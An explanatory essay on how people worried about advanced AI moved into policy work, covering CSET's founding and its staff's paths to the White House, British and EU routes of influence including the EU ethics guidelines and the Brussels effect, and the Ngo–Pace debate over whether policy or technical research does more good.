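| Helen Toner | Director of strategy | Open Philanthropy; research in Beijing for GovAI |
| Tessa Baker | Director of operations | Business research at Gartner; consultant to government agencies |
| Ben Buchanan | Faculty fellow | Georgetown teacher and author of a book on cybersecurity and relations between states |
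| Jamie Baker | Distinguished fellow | Chief judge of the military appeals court; State Department and National Security Council |
| Michael Sulmeyer | Senior fellow | Pentagon cyber policy and arms control; Harvard |

The career advice was meant to move talented people from technical research and other work into policy. Of these eight, only Toner came to CSET directly from the organisations that gave or funded that advice, and she had never been a technical safety researcher. The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner* dates her start in AI policy to 2016, the year before Brundage's guide. She thought then that very advanced AI was plausible within about two decades, and that society would need to do a lot to prepare for it. She was more concerned with helping a huge change go better than with a specific prediction of catastrophe.

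Matheny had moved from existential risk research into government years before 80,000 Hours recommended doing so. Open Philanthropy thought he was unusually attentive to the risks of new technology and broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible for the money. It had also asked leaders in defence and intelligence about his reputation, and they considered him credible. It believed nobody else combined these qualities to the same degree.

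The rest of the team moved in the opposite direction from the one the advisers had in mind. Murdick, Hannas, Sulmeyer and Jamie Baker already had careers in security, and CSET gave them a reason to spend their time on AI. Experienced officials bring contacts and credibility that beginners need decades to acquire, which is a practical advantage over sending young people into government and waiting for them to rise. But hiring someone to study AI and security does not make them share the funder's worries about advanced AI.

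Most of the career advice was written for US citizens, but Toner is Australian, and in 2019 she was still applying for a green card. The security clearances relevant to her required citizenship, and she expected her nine months in China to make getting one harder. So Toner, the founder with the strongest links to the advisers, could not yet take the kind of government job they recommended, but a think tank could employ her straight away.

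### What CSET planned to do

Toner gave Wiblin three main reasons why CSET had been able to start. Officials wanted to understand AI and could not easily tell good analysis from clichés, Matheny was available to lead the organisation, and Georgetown was willing to host it. Georgetown already had security experts and contacts with decision-makers, and its name reassured people who might not have joined an unknown organisation.

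CSET would work on AI for its first two years. Matheny explained in Georgetown University's *Q&A With Jason Matheny* that AI would have broad effects on security and that demand for policy analysis had grown much faster than supply. CSET had also considered biotechnology but did not want to compete with a centre at Johns Hopkins that was already doing good work. Toner told Wiblin that if AI became less important, as she suggested blockchain had, CSET could switch to another technology.

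The new institution's two main goals were to influence decisions through research and to train people who understood both machine learning and government, so that they could later take official posts. Research fellows, usually early in their careers but with a graduate degree, would each lead a project for a few months and then start another. Most projects would produce a long report and something shorter, such as a newspaper article. Staff would use these to arrange meetings with officials, and would also answer urgent questions from particular agencies. A separate team of data scientists collected public information on research papers, investment, job advertisements and CVs, on the theory that intelligence agencies tended to overlook public sources.

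CSET's early recommendations were modest and specific. One project looked at how the United States could attract and keep AI researchers, including by changing how it processed particular visas. CSET also advised the National Institute of Standards and Technology to set up a national test bed for AI products and develop technical standards for safety and reliability. Toner thought that if one organisation managed to write such standards, many others around the world would adopt them.

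None of these projects had to wait for the disentanglement research that Flynn thought must come first. Toner did not expect most of CSET's value to come from brilliant new ideas. Officials had no time to study how a rule worked and compare the alternatives, so CSET could help by doing that and giving them a short list of changes they could make.

Wiblin asked Toner, as a sceptic might, whether anyone could predictably influence something as chaotic as the US government, or whether it would be better for the government to stay out. Toner agreed that grand plans with many steps were unlikely to work. But she said different parts of the government were going to act on AI anyway, and she hoped to make their actions more likely to have the intended effects. She mentioned Robert Kennedy, who, in one biographer's account, influenced decisions in the Cuban missile crisis because he thought more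 about civilians than the others in the room did. She considered that a once-in-many-lifetimes opportunity, and thought people who chose a career hoping for something similar would most likely look back and feel they had not accomplished much.

CSET did not plan to study the kind of AI that its funder feared most. When Wiblin asked whether anyone at CSET or in Washington thought about machines capable of general reasoning, Toner said she found the subject interesting to read about at weekends but did not consider it in her day job. People in Washington were sceptical of the idea, and CSET wanted to help with decisions coming up soon.

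Open Philanthropy, which was worried about transformative AI, was funding CSET's studies of visas and technical standards. This makes sense if officials who trust an adviser on ordinary questions will also listen to that adviser about stranger ones. But CSET could have met all its own goals without reducing the risk that had led Open Philanthropy to fund it.

### Growth to August 2021

By August 2021, CSET had more than 50 full-time staff, up from about 30 at the time of Toner's interview two years earlier. It had published over 120 reports, or roughly four a month since it opened. Open Philanthropy had given it another $8 million that January and $38.92 million in August, which brought the total of the foundation's three grants to $101.92 million. CSET put its total funding for 2019 to 2025 at more than $100 million.

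CSET's list of official bodies that had cited its research is better evidence of the quality of its advice than the number of reports, which measures only effort. The list included the White House, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, though the commission's citation is weaker evidence because Matheny was one of its commissioners. Some of CSET's work addressed the funder's concerns directly. It published a policy brief on the growing harm from malfunctions as machine learning spreads, and began a series of introductions to AI safety research.

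CSET also reported progress on its aim of preparing people for government. Former staff were working at the National Security Council, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, Congress and elsewhere in government, and current staff held fellowships in the legislative and executive branches. CSET did not say how many people held these jobs and fellowships, or how many of them had been beginners when it hired them. The second number matters more for judging the training, because an experienced official who spends two years at a think tank and then returns to government did not learn the job there.

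### From CSET to the White House

Matheny made such a return in March 2021, when he joined President Biden's White House. According to MeriTalk's *Former IARPA Head Lands Three New White House Tech Roles*, he held three posts at once: deputy assistant to the president for technology and national security, coordinator for the same subjects at the National Security Council, and deputy director for national security at the Office of Science and Technology Policy. He had already helped lead the White House's 2016 plan for AI research, so he would have been a plausible candidate for these jobs even if CSET had never existed.

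CSET probably made more difference to Buchanan, who had been an academic and had also commented on 80,000 Hours' article about US policy careers. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) cites government records showing that Matheny hired him from CSET under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow specialists from universities and think tanks. Georgetown kept paying his salary, and the government reimbursed the university each month. Critics later objected to the donor connections behind such appointments. Buchanan said he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

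Ben Buchanan served for all four years of the Biden administration. He started as director for technology and national security on the National Security Council (CSIS, *International AI Policy*, 2024). From June 2023 to January 2025, he was the White House special adviser for AI (Legal Tech News, *The Race for AI Supremacy Is Fundamentally About National Security*, 2025), responsible for coordinating the administration's work on AI (Berkman Klein Center, *Ben Buchanan*). He now teaches at Johns Hopkins.

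This was much faster than the long climb through the civil service that 80,000 Hours had modelled. At least two of CSET's eight founders in the table were working in the White House within about three years of its launch. Their careers are a poor guide to an ordinary reader's chances, since Open Philanthropy had backed the team because its members were already well qualified. But they show how people could get into office when it mattered without a civil service career. Personal acquaintance also helped, since the man who hired Buchanan had just been his director. Flynn had wanted a career network within effective altruism, but this one formed in a university think tank that also employed people from outside the movement.

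Open Philanthropy had written that one of its reservations was Matheny's possible departure, and that it would have to reconsider its support if he left. Matheny went to the White House, and Murdick replaced him. About five months after Matheny's move, the foundation made the $38.92 million grant. By then it evidently believed that CSET could do well without Matheny, although his leadership had been a large part of the original case for supporting it. Matheny did not return to CSET, and became president of the research organisation RAND in July 2022, according to RAND's *Jason Matheny* (2023). Danzig sits on RAND's board, according to ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*.

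Toner joined OpenAI's board in 2021, which gave her more direct power over a large AI lab than CSET's founders had through any official post. She told The Cognitive Revolution that she was probably invited partly because so few people had several years' experience in AI policy and had taken the idea of human-level AI seriously for that long. In late 2023, she was one of the directors who removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he soon returned to the job.

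### How the founders' plan looked in 2025

Toner succeeded Murdick as head of CSET on 2 September 2025, according to CSET's announcement, *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025). CSET still had about 50 staff. In an interview with ChinaTalk, *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025), she recalled that when people heard the idea of a whole organisation for emerging technology and national security, they asked if she meant about four people.

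Her interviewer, Jordan Schneider, believed that CSET would not exist without Matheny, because only someone the funders trusted could have interested them in China and national security. That fits with how heavily Open Philanthropy's case relied on him. Toner remembered that around 2017, people in AI would tell her why AI was not really a race with China. She had to explain that security officials were preparing for a much wider rivalry, of which AI was only one part, and considered those arguments irrelevant.

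She thought CSET had shown other think tanks a new way to work, and gave as examples RAND's large programme on technology and security and the data graphics and translations that the Center for Strategic and International Studies now produces. RAND's programme may owe as much to Matheny's move there as to imitation of CSET. As evidence of direct influence, she cited a government agency that was choosing between terms such as "generative AI" and "foundation model" for an important document. The agency told CSET that one of CSET's short explainers had affected the choice. Officials also valued CSET's reports because anyone could forward a link to them, while internal studies were often classified.

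Toner said she had her "feet in two worlds". She came from the AI safety community, but most of her colleagues at CSET did not share its expectation that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, might arrive soon. In 2019 she kept the subject of AGI for weekends. By 2025 CSET was recruiting someone to work on the most advanced AI systems, because she thought researchers could now use CSET's methods to study the question by testing real systems and extrapolating from them.

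## Why did some people choose London or Brussels?

Citizenship rules kept Helen Toner and other foreigners out of many US government jobs. When 80,000 Hours announced its article on US policy careers, it warned that some of the best long-term posts would be closed to them. One reader asked if the European Union (EU) might be a good alternative. Niel Bowerman replied that EU work was probably valuable and that more expertise on AI would help there. But few, if any, of the top AI companies were in the EU apart from DeepMind, and Brexit would soon put DeepMind outside it. He thought British citizens might do better to work on British policy.

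Stefan Torges reached a similar view in *How Europe might matter for AI governance* (2019). He worked at the Effective Altruism Foundation, whose staff came mainly from European countries. He thought the best case for working in Europe was probably personal fit, since some people could achieve more there than in Washington, and he called the more general reasons "fairly weak".

One reason was Europe's global influence. The EU had the world's second-largest economy, and Britain, France and Germany had more say in international bodies than their populations would suggest. Another was that a resolution in such a body usually needs a majority, so it might help to have informed people in many capitals. Torges gave neither reason much weight, because a direct comparison of AI industries seemed to favour China over Europe. A commenter replied that his first reason would be Europe's enthusiasm for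 regulation. Torges asked whether this made Europe more important than the United States or China, and was told it did not.

These judgements were based on little knowledge of European government. Torges was not an expert in law or political science, and he wrote that nobody he had consulted knew a lot about how European institutions might affect AI. But personal fit is still a reason to choose Brussels, because a German who can't hold a senior job in Washington doesn't give one up by going there, even if the Washington job matters ten times as much.

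### Getting a hearing in Westminster

Oxford and Cambridge researchers could reach British politicians without changing jobs, because parliamentary committees ask outsiders for evidence. The House of Lords set up a committee on AI in 2017. Beard (2017) submitted *Written Evidence to Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* with help from five other researchers, three of them colleagues at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). It began with the benefits of AI and argued that the committee should care about who received them as well as how large they were. Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence also sent evidence, written mainly by its director, Stephen Cave, according to Beard's *Lords AI committee written evidence*.

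The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?* reports that written evidence from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute was explicit about long-term safety and offered help with policy. Nick Bostrom also appeared as a witness, but did not go into the risks. The committee's 2018 report endorsed CSER's evidence on cyber security, dual-use technology and a possible AI arms race. It did not recognise a risk from superintelligence, which worried the researchers most.

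They also had to compete with other experts. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson gave a statement on AI and future generations to a parliamentary body in 2018, and Bostrom spoke next. Bryson (2018) wrote that she would have corrected two things in his talk if she had spoken after him. Politicians who heard both had no easy way to tell who was right.

Allan Dafoe gave evidence to a parliamentary group on AI in London and spoke to the European Parliament's subcommittee on security and defence. Torges regarded both appearances, and CSER's evidence to the Lords, as exceptions in a community that had mainly studied the United States and China.

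### A parliamentary group for future generations

An all-party parliamentary group (APPG) brings together members of both houses of Parliament who are interested in a subject. APPGs have no formal powers or funding, so charities or companies pay for many of the more active ones.

Three members of a Cambridge student society, Natalie Jones, Mark O'Brien and Thomas Ryan, had studied how different countries represent the interests of people not yet born. CSER, which had helped to create the society, explained that an all-party parliamentary group (APPG) would give them direct access to political decision-making while keeping them independent of the government (CSER, 2017). Students set up the APPG for Future Generations in October 2017. It launched in Parliament on 22 January 2018, with Daniel Zeichner MP as chair and 17 other MPs and peers as members, including the astronomer Martin Rees (CSER,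 2018). *New APPG launched to fight for Future Generations* (Hanton, 2018) records that Rees named AI in his opening speech as one of three technological risks, along with biological and cyber risks.

Students and volunteers ran the APPG for Future Generations until March 2019. Sam Hilton, who had worked in the civil service and in effective altruism, then took over with Caroline Baylon, who had a background in defence and think tanks. *APPG for Future Generations Impact report* (Brian and Hilton, 2021) puts the cost of the 13 months to June 2021 at about £63,500, which paid for the equivalent of 1.7 full-time staff. Open Philanthropy's first grant to CSET was more than 100 times as much per year. The APPG grew from 23 members in March 2019 to 108 in June 2021.

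Brian and Hilton estimated that the group achieved one key policy win for roughly every £35,000 it spent. The main wins it claimed were a new Lords committee on risk, a government promise to review how it assesses risks, and Scottish government plans for a Future Generations Commissioner. None of these was specifically about AI, although the new committee covered technology. A House of Lords transcript shows that Beard and Cave were two of the four witnesses at the committee's session on technology. Cambridge researchers had therefore supported the group that helped create the committee, and then gave evidence to it.

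Hilton later followed up on these wins. By December 2025, the British government had made incremental improvements to how it manages extreme risks, and a Scottish commissioner looked somewhat unlikely. He thought more specific work on particular risks might have had more impact. This kind of follow-up is rare, and it is more useful than the original report because government promises can be counted long before anyone knows whether they changed anything.

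His review also shows how much a small organisation depends on its staff. After Baylon took over in 2022, the group moved towards defence, Ukraine and scenario planning. Hilton thought effective altruist funders might for a time have paid for work that did not closely match their interests. Baylon was running the group alone when she had to leave suddenly in early 2024, and it ceased to exist that March. It was holding events again by November 2025.

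### Joining the civil service

80,000 Hours introduced its guide to British government jobs in October 2017 (*New career review*, 2017), 15 months before its article on American AI policy. The guide, now called *Policy-oriented government jobs*, draws on conversations with eight civil servants, a senior political adviser and two former officials.

Foreigners had better prospects in Britain than in the United States. Some schemes, such as the one for diplomats, required British citizenship, but many posts were open to people from the Commonwealth, Switzerland, Turkey and the European Economic Area, which covers the EU and a few of its neighbours. An Australian such as Toner would have met the nationality rules for many of them.

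80,000 Hours suggested that people worried about AI work in the parts of government that deal with defence and national security, or in one of two science and technology offices. The Government Office for Science, with about 80 officials, studied the effects of future technology. One interviewee expected the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport to handle a lot of future AI policy. The government also created a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which could advise on AI but not regulate it. That advisory role suited people who wanted to think about AI risk, though a job at the Treasury or in the prime minister's office was probably better preparation for a senior post.

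Promotion was slow but fairly predictable. According to 80,000 Hours, someone on a graduate scheme would take about four years to reach grade 7, a middle-management rank, and a civil servant would need about 15 years to enter the senior civil service, which had roughly 5,100 members. A graduate who joined in late 2017 could therefore expect to reach grade 7 around the end of 2021 and the senior civil service in about 2032.

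British officials could have some influence over spending and policy. One told 80,000 Hours that she had decided how £250 million was spent in her area while working on a Treasury review, because ministers were looking only at larger sums. 80,000 Hours thought officials had the best chance of influencing policy when a minister cared enough to change something but not enough to manage the details.

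British civil servants keep their jobs when the government changes, so they can stay in a useful post more easily than American political appointees can. In return, they must be politically neutral and carry out ministers' decisions even when they disagree. 80,000 Hours told readers not to undermine this system, for instance by lying to a minister to get a better result. These duties limit the coordinated action that Carrick Flynn hoped for in 2017. Civil servants who share his worries can give ministers the same advice, but they can't push a policy through after ministers have rejected it.

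The EA Forum's *Impactful Government Careers* describes an organisation, formerly called the High Impact Policy Engine, that runs events, does research and offers career coaching for British civil servants who want to do the most good. In *How high impact are UK policy career paths?* (2020), D_M_x, a civil servant, noted that quite a few effective altruists seemed to be pursuing the same career. D_M_x had read plenty about such careers but still found it hard to tell where their impact came from.

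Jade Leung, who had noticed a missing stage in Flynn's argument in 2017, reached the British government by another route. She worked at GovAI and then OpenAI before joining what is now the UK AI Security Institute, where she became chief technology officer. She did not need to climb the civil service grades, because the new institute wanted people who already knew the subject and the companies. Her path is closer to 80,000 Hours' advice to work at a top AI laboratory first. Some people later moved from London to the EU. Friederike Grosse-Holz, a biologist with experience at the UK institute, now leads AI safety at the European Commission's AI Office, according to her CPDP profile.

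### What legal hold did Britain have over DeepMind?

DeepMind's presence in London was the strongest reason to think that British policy might matter for advanced AI. People could also try to influence the company from inside. Verity Harding, its first global head of public policy, helped found its policy and ethics teams, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Verity Harding*. But Torges expected only a limited number of policy jobs at DeepMind or OpenAI, so most people who wanted to influence the company would have to try from outside.

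Torges asked which legal or executive powers Britain and the EU had over DeepMind, and how those powers would change in a war or national emergency. He wanted this investigated more than anything else in his post, because Britain's influence might be "quite significant or barely relevant". He thought it was a fairly straightforward legal question that someone could research without first settling how AI would develop. He also suggested a historical study of how governments had treated foreign companies in wartime, including attempts to nationalise them. None of the comments under his post offered an answer.

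Britain can make laws for a company that employs people and does research in London, so it could in principle require safety tests or send inspectors. It has less control over what the company's American parent, Alphabet, does elsewhere. If British rules became too costly, Alphabet could move projects and staff to another country. In an emergency, the government could take over the London office, but that would not let it use computers abroad or make the researchers keep working. Taking over the office would also be a hostile act against a company from Britain's closest ally.

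Britain could still have some influence despite these limits. Moving a laboratory is expensive, and many researchers would not want to leave, so DeepMind would probably accept moderate rules. But because DeepMind could move, there was a limit to how much Britain could demand by itself. The case for a British career was therefore stronger for someone who thought modest rules would make AI safer than for someone who thought a government might have to stop a project altogether.

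### Ways into the EU institutions

Lauro Langosco (2019), in *AI policy careers in the EU*, tried to do for Brussels part of what Bowerman had done for Washington. Langosco had no experience in the field and compiled the guide from conversations with people in EU institutions, national governments and elsewhere. It covers three main institutions, which do different things with a proposed law:

| Institution | Its part in making a law | Usual way in | Main drawback |
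|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Officials draft it | A traineeship of about five months, then an entry-level post | Slow promotion and little choice of subject |
| Council of the EU | National governments negotiate and amend it | A job in a national civil service, then a Council working group | Officials represent their own government |
| European Parliament | Elected members amend it and vote on it | A traineeship, then a job with a member or a committee | Few promotions beyond the rank of adviser |

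The Commission employed about three-quarters of all EU staff. Its political leaders set the broad aims of a law, but Langosco wrote that only two or three fairly junior officers might draft the text. One person estimated it would probably take less than 20 years to become the Commission's top adviser on a subject such as robotics and AI. The greater difficulty was getting into the right department. Several people said staff had little say in where they were promoted, so someone interested in AI might spend years working on fisheries.

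The European Parliament offered a faster start, since many of its members' policy advisers get the job within four years of graduating. These advisers write amendments and help negotiate laws. Most of Langosco's sources thought the Council had more influence than Parliament, though some disagreed. Several also recommended aiming one level below the top, because ministers and senior officials have too much to read and leave the details to specialists.

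This plan differed from the one for Washington, which depended on people reaching senior posts. If three officials draft a law, one well-informed person among them could matter a great deal without ever becoming senior, but that person has to be on the right team while it writes the text. The Commission published its proposal for an AI law in April 2021, about 17 months after Langosco's guide. Someone who read the guide and applied for a traineeship would barely have had time to complete the traineeship and find a permanent job. The advice therefore came too late for newcomers to write that draft, although they could still help to amend it.

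Langosco was very uncertain but leaned towards starting in a national government rather than the EU. People moved from national governments to the EU more often than the reverse. National governments also controlled defence, most foreign policy and their own AI strategies, so an EU career was a bet that trade rules, product standards and perhaps research funding would matter most.

Readers thought Langosco had missed some of the best positions. One suggested the personal advisers to the commissioners who lead the Commission, and said a single adviser was reportedly behind most of the EU's data protection law. Another thought the first member of Parliament to become known as an expert on AI safety could have overwhelming influence, as long as the subject was not controversial. It would be hard to keep the subject uncontroversial once AI companies had money at stake.

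### Charlotte Stix's route

Torges called Charlotte Stix's work the most relevant exception to the focus on the United States and China. After studying philosophy and cognitive science, she worked on emerging technologies and future generations at the World Future Council in London. She worked in the European Commission's AI and robotics unit in Luxembourg in 2017 and 2018, according to European Forum Alpbach's *Charlotte Stix*. The Centre for Science and Policy at Cambridge says she oversaw projects worth €18 million and was the youngest person ever to join the team.

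Stix then moved to Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre as a researcher and policy officer. While there, she advised Element AI, a Canadian start-up, and wrote the European AI Newsletter, according to DigiChina's *Charlotte Stix*. Jack Clark recommended this kind of project to newcomers.

Stix later worked with the Commission again, coordinating its High-Level Expert Group on AI. Gesellschaft für Informatik's *Charlotte Stix* lists this as her most recent role in 2021, when she was studying for a doctorate on AI governance at Eindhoven. She now heads AI governance at Apollo Research, which tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, according to the World Economic Forum's *Charlotte Stix*.

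She left the Commission after about a year, became known for her knowledge of European AI policy, and came back to a role near the centre of it, without spending decades rising through one institution. Hers is a single, unusually successful career, so it is weak evidence of the average entrant's chances. But it suggests a way around the fisheries problem, because someone the Commission wants for their AI expertise does not have to wait for a transfer to the right department.

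### Who shaped the EU's ethics guidelines?

A reader commented on Langosco's guide that various "EA-type people" had tried, and apparently failed, to influence the EU's ethics guidelines for AI. Two others asked what had happened, but nobody explained. Other records show that the comment was largely right about long-term risk.

In March 2018, the European Commission (2018) invited applications to join the expert group that wrote the guidelines, and the group first met that June. According to VentureBeat's *European Commission names 52 experts to its AI advisory board*, the Commission chose the 52 members from 500 applicants. One was Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, an early investor in DeepMind and a co-founder of CSER. According to CSER's *EU ethics guidelines published*, two of its researchers, Haydn Belfield and Shahar Avin, also contributed advice. People worried about existential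 risk therefore had a member in the group and could send it suggestions.

Another member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, had the job of defining "red lines", or uses of AI that Europe should never allow, together with Urs Bergmann of the online retailer Zalando. Klöver and Fanta interviewed members of the group for *No red lines* and reported that Metzinger and Bergmann held workshops and came up with several red lines, including research on autonomous weapons, government scoring of citizens, and AI systems that hide what they are. Companies and industry associations supplied 26 of the 52 members, and Metzinger said that industry pressed the group to remove the term "red lines".

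A leaked early draft contained red lines, according to the law firm Freshfields' *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*. The published *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) instead discussed "critical concerns", and the group admitted that it had not agreed on how serious they were. The European Commission received over 500 comments on that draft. The final guidelines, published in April 2019, had no red lines and were not binding.

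The section on long-term risks had different opponents. Metzinger and others had written about systems that might become conscious or independent of people. Metzinger considered this very unlikely but thought the guidelines should not ignore it. Klöver and Fanta reported that two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave the group if the section stayed. The final text mentions such risks only in a footnote, which adds that many members considered them unrealistic.

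Häggström (2019), a Swedish mathematician who writes about existential risk, confirmed that none of the text he and Metzinger had worked on together reached the final version. This is the clearest evidence for the reader's remark, but it does not show what Tallinn, Belfield or Avin asked for, or whether they got it. People worried about AI accidents would have welcomed "technical robustness and safety", one of the seven requirements in the final guidelines, but they may not have been responsible for it.

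Industry's influence cannot explain the whole result, because respected academics objected to the long-term section. More places in the group would have solved that problem only if the new members could persuade colleagues that the risks were real. The Lords committee had accepted Cambridge's nearer-term concerns but left out superintelligence, and CSET avoided the subject in Washington at about the same time. In all three cities, people worried about advanced AI found it easier to get officials to listen to them than to get officials to take up their main concern.

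In an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger wrote that the guidelines were a compromise he was not proud of, but that he thought they were the best document in the world on the subject.

### How could European rules affect American companies?

Few leading AI companies were based in the EU, so EU officials would have to influence developers abroad to affect advanced AI. The main reason to think they could was the Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules beyond Europe. Companies that sell worldwide often find it easier to follow EU rules everywhere than to make a special version for Europe. Other governments also copy EU laws. Torges wrote that China had apparently modelled its data privacy rules largely on the EU's, and that California seemed to have done the same.

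A company that stays in the European market would apply a European rule everywhere if that cost less than maintaining two versions of its product. Suppose an American company earns $500 million a year from an AI service in Europe, and following a new EU safety rule costs it $100 million. It stays in Europe because it still makes $400 million there. Using the European version everywhere would cost another $30 million, while maintaining two versions would cost $50 million. The company chooses one version, so people in Texas get a product that follows the European rule. If a second version cost only $10 million, the company would make two and follow the rule only in Europe.

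The example concerns a product on sale in Europe. The rule would not cover a powerful system that a company built in California and used only internally. This was a serious gap for people who feared losing control of a system during development. Torges suggested a less direct benefit, that even rules that applied only in Europe might slow research at the companies that had to follow them.

Torges also listed other ways in which Europe might matter. European countries could join or refuse to join American sanctions on strategic technology, stop Chinese companies from buying European ones, or mediate between the United States and China, as Switzerland might. Europe's plans to build up its AI industry could intensify the race between those two countries or add a more careful competitor. He found the effects of those plans hard to predict and thought they were probably the least important of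 the possibilities.

### Would EU work matter if AI advanced quickly?

The argument about Europe continued for years. MichaelA's *Collection of work* (2022) lists 14 contributions from 2019 to the start of 2023, nine of them from 2022, after the Commission proposed its AI law. Opponents pointed out that the EU had little say over military research, where a government might build advanced AI in secret. They also argued that EU rules would slow American developers more than Chinese ones, because American companies earn more of their money in Europe.

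MathiasKB (2022), in *EU's importance for AI governance is conditional on AI trajectories*, offered one explanation for part of the disagreement. He took legal scholar Anu Bradford's five conditions for the Brussels effect and asked whether each would hold in two scenarios. In the first, private companies improve AI gradually. In the second, governments and a few companies race towards a sudden breakthrough that gives the winner nearly everything.

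| Condition | Gradual progress | Sudden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| The EU wants to regulate | Holds | Holds |
| Its market is too valuable to give up | Holds | Fails, because winning the race is worth more |
| It has the power and ability to regulate | Holds | Fails, because member states block rules that conflict with their interests |
| Developers cannot escape by moving | Holds | Fails, because those that move overtake those that stay |
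| Separate versions cost too much | Holds | Holds |

The invented example shows the second condition most clearly. A company will spend $100 million to keep $500 million a year of European business. But if the same rule delays it by six months in a race for a prize worth $100 billion, it will leave Europe even if the delay lowers its chance of winning by only one percentage point, because that point is worth $1 billion, twice its annual European income.

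A commenter doubted that companies would resist regulation so strongly. The commenter argued that as AI improved, managers and shareholders might come to fear losing control and accept high costs for safety, or welcome help from a competent outside body. MathiasKB agreed that his two scenarios were too simple. They tied together several things that can vary separately, including the speed of progress and whether governments or companies led it. A fast advance by companies that still needed European customers would leave the EU with more influence than his table suggests.

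An EU career looks weakest in scenarios where AI advances suddenly, which 80,000 Hours had suggested its readers concentrate on. Someone who agreed with Miles Brundage that AI would probably advance gradually had a better reason to choose Brussels than the one Torges gave. For a European who expected a sudden breakthrough, the best argument for Brussels was still that they could not get hired in Washington.

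## Why did some people object to sending talent into policy?

People also disagreed about whether to go into policy at all because they had different expectations of how fast AI would advance. In 2018, Richard Ngo and Ben Pace, both from the community trying to reduce existential risk, publicly debated the question at a community centre in Berkeley, California. They used double crux, a method in which two people look for a belief that would change both their minds if it turned out to be false. They did not find one that day, but they kept talking, and Ngo later described where they differed in *Some cruxes on impactful alternatives to AI policy work*.

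His account favours his own side, as he warned readers. Pace made some edits and accepted the wording of the main disagreements as broadly accurate, but did not find time to write the full reply he had hoped to. He also admitted that he had spent at most 20 to 30 hours thinking about policy careers.

### Was policy a good place for big wins?

Pace thought that talented people with initiative could do better outside AI policy, which he considered a poor place to find a huge win or to learn how to look for one. His argument relied on heavy-tailed distributions, in which a few extreme cases account for much of the average. Wealth is heavy-tailed because the richest people have millions of times more than the typical person. Pace thought that the impact of small groups had become much more like wealth since the industrial revolution, and that people should therefore work hard at learning to make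 long-shot bets.

Pace and 80,000 Hours both argued from the small chance of an enormous benefit, but they disagreed about where the enormous benefits were. 80,000 Hours therefore could not answer his objection by pointing to that chance.

Ngo replied that people can succeed without changing what happens. If Facebook had not become the leading social network, MySpace would have, and if Newton had not invented calculus, Leibniz would have. A slightly better company can earn vastly more than its rivals, but money was not what the community most lacked. One commenter thought start-ups made more difference than this suggested, because a company with a billion users may be stuck with arbitrary early choices that a rival would have made differently, but could not think of a convincing example. Another challenged Ngo's claim that information technology had hardly raised productivity, citing American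 growth from the 1990s to the mid-2000s, and Ngo withdrew the claim.

Ngo's main argument for policy was that governments are large and can force people to do things. They drove the eradication of smallpox, the development of space technology and the creation of the internet, and a single law can be one of the rare events Pace was looking for. Ngo also thought an unusual goal does not require unusual methods. A start-up with a strange idea should probably still raise money in the ordinary way, and people worried about AI could likewise copy what had worked for other movements.

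These examples show what governments can do, but not how likely a newcomer is to make them do it. Ngo thought the chances were good because the community had links to leading universities and technology companies, friends who would probably reach high office, and enough money to lobby. It lacked wide public support, but he did not think that was essential. It also did not know what to ask for, which he thought made policy research more valuable.

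One commenter estimated that serious lobbying would take 120 lobbyists and $35 million a year. This was 1% of the roughly 12,000 active lobbyists in Washington and of the roughly $3.5 billion that organised interests spent each year on lobbying the federal government. The $35 million is nearly four times what AI Impacts forecast the whole field would spend in 2017. The commenter thought AI advocates could not yet use that much, and that it would be a mistake to spend it before they knew which policies would help.

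Ngo also described how policy experts might gain influence without lobbying on that scale. Within a few decades, AI systems less capable than people might cause mass unemployment or large security breaches. Governments would then panic and turn to whichever advisers were available. He took the idea from the economist Milton Friedman, who thought what people do in a crisis depends on the ideas already in circulation. Ngo also cited the influence of a British think tank, the Institute of Economic Affairs, on Margaret Thatcher. But the plan works only if AI causes a crisis that governments survive and learn from before anyone builds the most dangerous systems, and Ngo acknowledged that he was assuming slow progress.

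### What they really disagreed about

Ngo thought researchers would probably find a technical way to make advanced AI safe, but that most solutions would also need careful oversight. He thought the chance of getting that oversight was roughly even. Pace thought a technical solution was unlikely, but expected people to use it properly if someone found one. Ngo also put more weight than Pace did on advanced AI being a long way off and arriving gradually.

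The table shows why this matters so much. All the figures are invented except Ngo's 50%.

| | A view like Ngo's | A view like Pace's |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding a technical solution | 70% | 20% |
| Chance of using it well, if found | 50% | 90% |
| Chance of both | 35% | 18% |
| Gain from adding 10 points to the first chance | 5 points | 9 points |
| Gain from adding 10 points to the second chance | 7 points | 2 points |

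Someone with Ngo's view would expect more from policy work, and someone with Pace's would expect far more from technical research, even if they agreed completely about how governments work. This helps explain why arguing about Facebook and smallpox did not settle the disagreement.

Pace's confidence that people would use a solution well is hard to reconcile with the fear of a race to the bottom. His doubts about finding a solution are also not a good reason to ignore policy. In the table, policy affects only how people use a solution, but governments can also pay for research or slow AI down. One commenter noted that the time available for solving the problem depends heavily on the decisions of armies and companies, which were then under no particular pressure to decide well.

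Pace also preferred a small and very committed community, while Ngo wanted a broad one with a standard path for people who work better inside an institution than on their own, and he counted himself among them. That is a good argument for having policy jobs available, but it does not show that those jobs do more good than the alternatives.

### Why not work at a lab?

80,000 Hours itself gave a reason not to go to Washington, at least at first. Its article on US policy careers recommends a policy job at a leading AI company over a similarly senior one in Washington. The article's current list of companies is Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Intel and OpenAI. That list reflects later editing, so the original advice may have been worded differently.

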